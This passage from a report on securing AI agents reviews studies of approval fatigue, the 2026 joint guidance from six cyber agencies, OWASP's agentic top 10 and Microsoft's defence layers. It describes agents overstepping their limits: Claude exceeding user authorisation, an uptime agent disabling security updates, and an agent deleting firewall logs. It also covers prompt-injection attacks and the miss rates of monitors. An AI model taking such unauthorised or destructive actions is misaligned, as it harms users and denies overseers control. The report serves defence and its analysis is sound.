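However, other evidence supports the finding on fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may be worse, since people tend to overstate their own care. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete data or to gain extra privileges, so people may still pay attention when a request looks serious.

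Frequent approval prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or turned off prompts for certain commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

### Studies of people supervising agents

Office staff may behave differently from programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry, who each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions, though no attacker was involved.

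Yan compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 40% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 46% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |

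In the third arrangement, people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, although "never" would have blocked unwanted actions, and then approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts did not make people more selective. Yan recruited some of this group separately, after the random assignment, so the comparison with the other arrangements is not fully randomised. Approving an action was not always a mistake, since some people may have wanted the lounge pass.

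Better information in approval prompts may help more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, a user says that an auditor may receive only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file of individual invoices. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, so a prompt that shows only the file's name and the recipient gives no reason to refuse.

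Volunteers approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests when they saw only a short description. The rate fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact inputs to the tool, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps. It was 24.2% for a fourth version that gave the same facts but stated the combined effect of those steps. The last improvement could be due to chance, because each version had only 20 users.

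With the extra information in the fourth version, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short description, and volunteers approved 85.8% of legitimate requests, compared with 91.7%. Half the requests the volunteers saw were bad, which probably kept them more alert than an employee who sees one bad request a year.

Supervision can help when the problem is visible on the screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) covers agents that use websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. They often avoided it by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

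A longer record of an agent's work does not always help the people checking it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked a computer-using agent's work from such records. Hossain and colleagues note that one of the designs tested helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence. People may also fail to notice their own lapses. Users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could describe times when they had supervised an AI less closely, but often had not noticed at the time. Asking staff whether they review requests carefully is therefore a poor way to find out whether they do.

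### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose an employee reviews 200 requests from an agent each working day, one of which is harmful, and approves 93% of requests, whether or not they are harmful. On average, they reject 14 requests a day, but they have only a 7% chance of rejecting the harmful one. Over 20 working days, about 19 of the 20 harmful requests would go ahead.

This result depends on the assumption that harmful requests get no extra scrutiny. An excellent reviewer who rejected the harmful request and 13 harmless ones would also approve 93% of the total. An approval rate alone cannot distinguish the two reviewers, which is why Anthropic's test with a known dangerous command is more informative. Suppose the reviewer catches 17% of harmful requests among the day's first 50 and 5% after that, roughly as the testers did. If the harmful request is equally likely to come at any point in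 the day, the chance of catching it is

0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 5% = 8%,

which is close to the original 7%.

Now suppose that software handles routine requests and sends the reviewer only the five with serious consequences. The chance of stopping the harmful request is the chance that the software sends it to the reviewer multiplied by the chance that the reviewer rejects it. The table assumes that the software sends it to the reviewer 89% of the time, the rate at which auto mode blocked dangerous commands, and otherwise lets it run. The last two rows use rejection rates from Hossain and colleagues' study.

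| Arrangement | Harmful request reaches the reviewer | Reviewer rejects it | Harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 requests, 93% approved | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| Five requests, 93% approved | 89% | 7% | 6% |
| Five requests with short descriptions | 89% | 45% | 40% |
| Five requests with the combined effect explained | 89% | 76% | 67% |

Sending reviewers fewer requests improves review only if the software recognises which actions are consequential and reviewers spend the saved time on the requests that remain. Recognising consequential actions is hard when the harm builds up over several ordinary steps. People in Yan's study who approved every action took about eight seconds over each one. At that pace, 200 requests take about 27 minutes, so a reviewer could spend more than five minutes on each of five requests in the same time.

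The approval request must also show what the user originally asked for and what the action will do. The reviewer must know enough to judge the request. An office worker, for example, may recognise a wrong supplier but not a dangerous cloud permission. The reviewer must also be able to refuse without being blamed for delaying the work.

Staying alert may be the hardest condition to meet. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight matters most in rare events, which automation leaves people least prepared to handle. It suggests measuring how well oversight works. A company could do this by occasionally inserting a fake harmful request that cannot run and recording how often reviewers reject it.

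Software that blocked all five requests would stop the harmful one 89% of the time, more often than any arrangement in the table, but it would also block four legitimate actions a day. A reviewer who can overrule the software therefore mainly preserves useful work, but reduces security somewhat. That trade-off may be worthwhile for an email to a new customer, but not for an irreversible deletion.

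### Training people to work with agents

No published trial appears to have tested whether agent-specific training helps staff prevent or catch attacks. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who propose using their simulated tasks as a "security flight simulator" in which people can safely experience an attack. Among participants who noticed a problem under the two stronger warnings, more than 90% said they would be more cautious in future. However, most participants noticed nothing, and the researchers did not test whether those who did were more cautious afterwards. *TrainShield* (2026) describes general security lessons that appear when a relevant event occurs, but its evaluation relied on a questionnaire given to 18 testers.

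A better trial would randomly assign staff to receive training on AI agents or no training, then record for several months what access they granted, which test requests they rejected and what they reported. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for training depends on reasoning about particular jobs.

Reporting is the most promising of these, because it can succeed even if most people notice nothing. Having many chances to report an attack helps the defender, just as repeated attempts help a persistent attacker. As an illustration, if 100 employees see the same odd behaviour from an agent and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 63%. If training raised each person's chance to 2%, it would be about 87%. The benefit depends on the attack leaving something visible and on someone acting on the report, which Cline failed to do. Ho and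 colleagues did not measure reporting, but they note earlier evidence that some staff report phishing quickly enough to help defend everyone else.

Training might also prevent some careless grants of access, such as the Vercel employee's grant to Context.ai. Deciding whether to connect a mailbox is easier to teach than spotting a planted instruction, because the employee sees the request and rarely has to make the choice. A short rule, such as asking IT before connecting any tool to mail or files, may be enough. But the phishing trials give little reason to expect everyone to follow it, so it should supplement an administrator's block.

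Training for developers and administrators could have a larger effect per person, since one of their decisions can protect a whole company. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance and planned tasks with the agent, as well as watching it and checking finished work. Developers can learn to keep publishing credentials away from an agent that reads strangers' text, and administrators can learn to limit an execution role's permissions. An employer can check both skills more reliably by inspecting the resulting configuration than by asking people whether they feel prepared.

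### Taking decisions away from staff

Software can make more of the decisions instead. Ho and colleagues suggest that technical measures may be a better investment than phishing training. One of their examples is a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website, which protects people who haven't noticed that a site is fake. For agents, a narrow execution role or a rule about trusted recipients works the same way.

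Hossain and colleagues tested such a control separately from their user study. Their software used provenance tracking, as CaMeL does, and blocked actions that broke the user's restrictions or that it could not assess. In 120 attacked runs per model, it cut forbidden actions carried out from 52 to 6 with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. For these tests, the researchers assumed that the software had a complete record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing, completion of harmless tasks fell to 77%.

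Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test with paid testers, because people chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for riskier work.

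In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but misclassified the action as authorised. A request to clean up code, for example, does not necessarily authorise overwriting its history. Users know best what they meant, so there is good reason to keep asking them about actions that are both ambiguous and hard to undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

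The evidence supports removing routine approvals and keeping human review for a few important decisions. The office assistant could answer ordinary questions from known customers without approval, while software blocked it from sending company files to unfamiliar addresses. If an email asked to change a supplier's bank details, someone in finance could phone the supplier on a number already on file instead of relying on the assistant's explanation.

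## The 2026 guidance from six national cyber security agencies

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises organisations on what an agent may do alone and what a person must approve. The directorate's cyber security centre wrote it with five other agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is the first joint guidance from these five allied countries specifically on AI agents, according to *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

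The agencies address government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance is not legally binding, and the NSA (2026) only "encouraged" organisations to adopt the measures. Crowell & Moring nevertheless thinks compliance expectations will grow, and advises companies to keep records of how they reduced the risks.

### Five classes of risk

The agencies divide the risks into five classes. One is privilege risks, which arise when an agent has more access than its job needs, or when an attacker steals or imitates its identity. An example is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

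Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up an agent. In the agencies' scenario, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker who compromises the agent's scheduling component can use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time. The attacker can then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

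Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its owners did not intend, with or without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. In another scenario, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs and does so, even though the insider does not have that permission.

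Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data, which let one agent's false output become another's input. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to an action, such as a payment, and nobody can work out afterwards which one caused a mistake.

The classes overlap. The old default roles on AgentCore, for example, were a configuration fault that gave agents excessive privileges. The list is therefore more useful for checking that a review is complete than for counting or ranking incidents.

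### Advice from design to operation

The guidance contains 108 recommendations for four stages of an agent's life. The advice on design and development is mainly for developers, and the advice on deployment and operation for vendors and operators.

At the design stage, developers should give each agent its own identity, refuse access to any agent not on a trusted list, and set explicit limits on what an agent can plan. During development, they should test agents in simulated environments and at different levels of autonomy, and build in a way to return to an earlier version that worked.

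The agencies recommend deploying agents in phases. An agent starts with little access and gets more as its owner gains confidence in it, and the owner should remove access after failures. For example, a company might first let an agent read invoices and suggest payments, then let it prepare payments for a person to approve, and later let it pay small bills from known suppliers by itself.

The agencies do not specify how much evidence should justify each expansion. If an agent handles 500 invoices without a harmful error, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar invoices is below about 0.6%. But the pilot may not have included any attacks, so a clean record is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to one. The company would also need to simulate attacks before each expansion.

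Operation has the most recommendations, with 37, and 14 of these concern monitoring and auditing. Operators should record an agent's prompts, tool calls, use of memory and changes to its privileges, and have software raise an alert or pause the agent when it behaves unusually. Agents should not be able to write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them.

The agencies acknowledge that agents produce bulky, repetitive logs that make important events hard to find. They recommend storing logs efficiently without losing critical information, but leave operators to decide what is critical. A sensible minimum would be to record every tool call with its inputs, the identity that made the call, and the source of any outside text the agent had already read. An investigator would need all of these to trace a payment back to a planted email.

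The agencies devote much less space to incident response. They advise organisations to write and test procedures for detecting a compromised agent, containing it and recovering. The UK agency added some detail in interim advice on 20 August. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the agency wants organisations to name who is responsible for agent operations and to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connections to the network and to its model.

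Halting an agent does not stop a thief who has already copied its credentials, as the AgentCore and Context.ai cases showed. A response plan also needs a way to cancel those credentials, confirm that they no longer work, and check the agent's memory for planted notes.

### Which layers receive the most attention

The table sorts the 108 recommendations by the layer of defence that would do most of the work.

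| Layer | Approximate number | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 53 | Permissions, identity checks, filters, isolation and model training |
| Processes | 44 | Testing, monitoring, governance and phased deployment |
| People | 6 | Human approval and general AI literacy |
| Platforms | 5 | Checking outside components and tools |

Many recommendations could go in more than one row. Human approval, for instance, also needs software that pauses the agent. Sorting them differently might give processes more recommendations than systems, but people and platforms would probably still have far fewer.

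The thin coverage of platforms is a weakness, because unsafe platform defaults contributed to both the AgentCore and Vercel cases. The agencies recommend safe defaults mainly for how an agent should behave when it is uncertain or when something fails. None of the 108 recommendations directly covers an employee who connects an outside agent to a work account, as happened at Vercel. The UK's August advice partly fills this gap. Mascellino reports that it counts OAuth grants and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius.

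The only recommendation on staff training is to build AI literacy. Given the small effects in the phishing trials, this low priority is defensible. The reliance on human approval is harder to defend, because the agencies require it for high-impact actions without discussing approval fatigue. They do make the important point that the system's designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval. If the agent decides, an attacker who misleads it can also make it skip the approval request.

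### A procurement agent with too much access

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with an agent that approves purchases and deals with suppliers. To avoid delays, its owner gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when the agent is deployed. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its usual job, which delays detection.

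The agencies recommend controls for each step but do not estimate their costs. The last column shows the work that each control would probably create.

| Step | Recommended control | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives broad, lasting access | Minimum permissions, with temporary credentials for sensitive actions | Staff must update permissions as the job changes, and some legitimate work stops until they do |
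| Other agents trust its output | Authenticated messages, and separate agents for reading and acting | More software to maintain and keys to renew |
| An attacker compromises a minor tool | A list of approved tools and versions, regularly rechecked | A review whenever a tool changes |
| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments | Human approval of high-impact actions | Staff time and slower payments |
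| The logs look normal | Independent monitoring that compares the agent's actions with its approved goals | Log storage and time spent on false alarms |

PromptArmor found that 37% of the connectors it tracked changed within six weeks. At that rate, a company with 20 connectors would have to review more than 60 changes a year. If an agent made 100 payments a day and a person spent three minutes approving each, approval would take five hours a day. Reviewing only the ten largest or most unusual payments would take half an hour. If monitoring software wrongly flagged 1% of 2,000 daily actions, someone would have to look into 20 false alarms a day. Koch notes that small and mid-sized firms often lack round-the-clock security monitoring, so many could not run this monitoring properly by themselves.

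Two of the controls would help less here than they appear to. Authenticated messages prove which agent sent a request, but a compromised agent can send a fraudulent request with a genuine signature. If the procurement agent had its own identity, the log would correctly name it but would not show that an attacker was directing it. Investigators would also need a record of which tool's output the agent had read before it approved the payment.

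The most worthwhile control may be the old accounting rule that the person who approves a purchase cannot also pay for it. The agencies recommend this kind of separation in general terms. If the agent could only propose payments to suppliers already on file, and a separate system with its own credentials released the money, the attacker would gain much less. Unlike monitoring, this control works even if nobody notices the attack. It would cause some delay when the company took on a new supplier.

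### Whether agents should do only low-risk work

The strictest advice in the guidance is that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies argue that nobody can yet reliably verify that an agent is secure, because standards and security tools for agents are immature and an agent may behave differently under test. Until this improves, they want organisations to put containment and the ability to undo actions ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

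Taken literally, this advice would rule out much of what companies buy agents to do. An agent that searches an office mailbox handles sensitive data, and so does one that answers a customer's question from that customer's contract. The advice would also restrict agents that help defend networks, because security work usually involves sensitive systems.

The agencies' other statements are less strict. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate encouraged organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope", which makes low-risk work a starting point instead of a limit. The directorate was responding to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, not to signs that agents had become safer, although it stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for a test. The UK's August advice includes controls for higher-risk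 deployments, which implies that some organisations will go beyond low-risk uses. Even the May guidance recommends that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, which would seldom arise if organisations used agents only for low-risk tasks.

Some organisations had already gone further when the guidance appeared. In its announcement, CISA (2026) described agents as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments", though it gave no figures. Hundreds of companies had connected Drift's chat agent to their customer records by August 2025. Small businesses were more cautious, or slower. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* cites a survey in which 43% of small and medium-sized Australian firms reported some use of AI between December 2025 and February 2026, but agents remained largely unused. All this evidence dates from the guidance's publication in May or earlier,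 so it does not show whether organisations have since followed the advice.

A bigger problem is that a task's sensitivity is a poor guide to how dangerous the agent is. Cline's agent answered public questions about public code, which sounds low-risk, yet strangers could use it to reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software. An agent that searches salary records may be fairly safe if it lacks the other two parts of the lethal trifecta. The agencies' advice never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access addresses this problem better than their rule about tasks. That rule is too crude to be permanent, but it is sensible for an organisation that cannot yet run the controls in the guidance.

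### OWASP's list and Microsoft's layers

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes free security advice, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* gives short definitions, which come down to the following:

1. **Goal hijack:** planted instructions or content redirect the agent.
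2. **Tool misuse:** the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
3. **Identity and privilege abuse:** an attacker exploits the agent's credentials or delegated access.
4. **Supply chain vulnerabilities:** an outside tool, agent or update is compromised.
5. **Unexpected code execution:** the agent writes or runs code that does harm.
6. **Memory and context poisoning:** false stored information affects later actions.
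7. **Insecure communication between agents:** an attacker fakes or alters their messages.
8. **Cascading failures:** one fault spreads through connected systems.
9. **Exploitation of human trust:** a person approves something unsafe because the agent seems reliable.
10. **Rogue agents:** an agent acts harmfully beyond its intended scope.

OWASP's list is for people who build, defend or decide whether to use agents. OWASP organises it by what can go wrong, while the six agencies organise most of their advice by when someone should act. The two work well together, and the agencies recommend OWASP's work as a source for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. Descope, which sells identity software, quotes OWASP's recommendation to issue "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task". A developer can act on that more easily than on a general instruction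 to limit privileges.

Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* divides an agent's defence into four layers. The model layer shapes how the agent reasons, and the safety system layer contains filters and logging. The application layer determines which tools, data and actions the agent may use. The positioning layer covers what users are told about the product's abilities and limits. The first three mostly fall within the systems layer defined earlier, so Microsoft's scheme has no separate layer for an organisation's routines for reviewing agents and responding to incidents.

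Microsoft mainly addresses organisations that build their own agents. It calls the application layer decisive because builders fully control only that layer. Its advice is narrower than the agencies' but more precise about where a control belongs. It advises builders to start agents with no permissions, divide broad jobs among agents with narrow jobs, and write the conditions for human review in code so that the model cannot skip it.

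This division of responsibility suits a company that builds an agent from Microsoft's components, but not one that buys a finished assistant and depends on the vendor to fix flaws such as EchoLeak. Microsoft also sells products for controlling agents, so it benefits when customers accept responsibility for the most important work.

### Whether the advice has measured support

The agencies give no measured effect for any of their 108 recommendations. They also admit that tests of agents' security can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real conditions. They say this makes reliable validation "nearly impossible".

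OWASP mostly offers a different kind of evidence, drawn from real incidents. OWASP (2025) calls its guidance "data-driven" and drew on more than 100 contributors, with a review board that included experts from public bodies. The launch article by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, names an example for six of the ten risks, including EchoLeak for goal hijack. Such incidents are good evidence that a risk is real, but they do not show how much a recommended control reduces it. Microsoft's account of its four layers contains no measurements either.

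The trials and tests described earlier cover a few of the controls that the guidance recommends, such as restricting an agent's tools and having a person or a second model review its actions. This report has no comparable evidence for other recommendations, such as giving agents trust scores or making them prove that they are running unmodified code.

If software correctly denies an agent access to the payroll database, a planted email cannot make the agent open it. A company does not need a trial to show this, but it does need to measure how often the restriction blocks legitimate work. Controls that depend on recognising an attack need testing because their value depends on how often they succeed. For example, the agencies suggest having redundant agents check each other's output, but this may add little if the agents share one model and its weaknesses.

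The lack of measurements makes it hard to decide what to do first, especially for a company that cannot afford all 108 measures. Koch ranks measures by urgency, placing stronger sign-in methods and email protection in the first 30 days, but bases the ranking on a synthesis of published sources, not an experiment. An organisation could collect better evidence by running the same simulated attacks and ordinary tasks before and after it adds a control. The agencies ask organisations to share the results of such evaluations, which would give smaller companies some basis for deciding which controls to choose.
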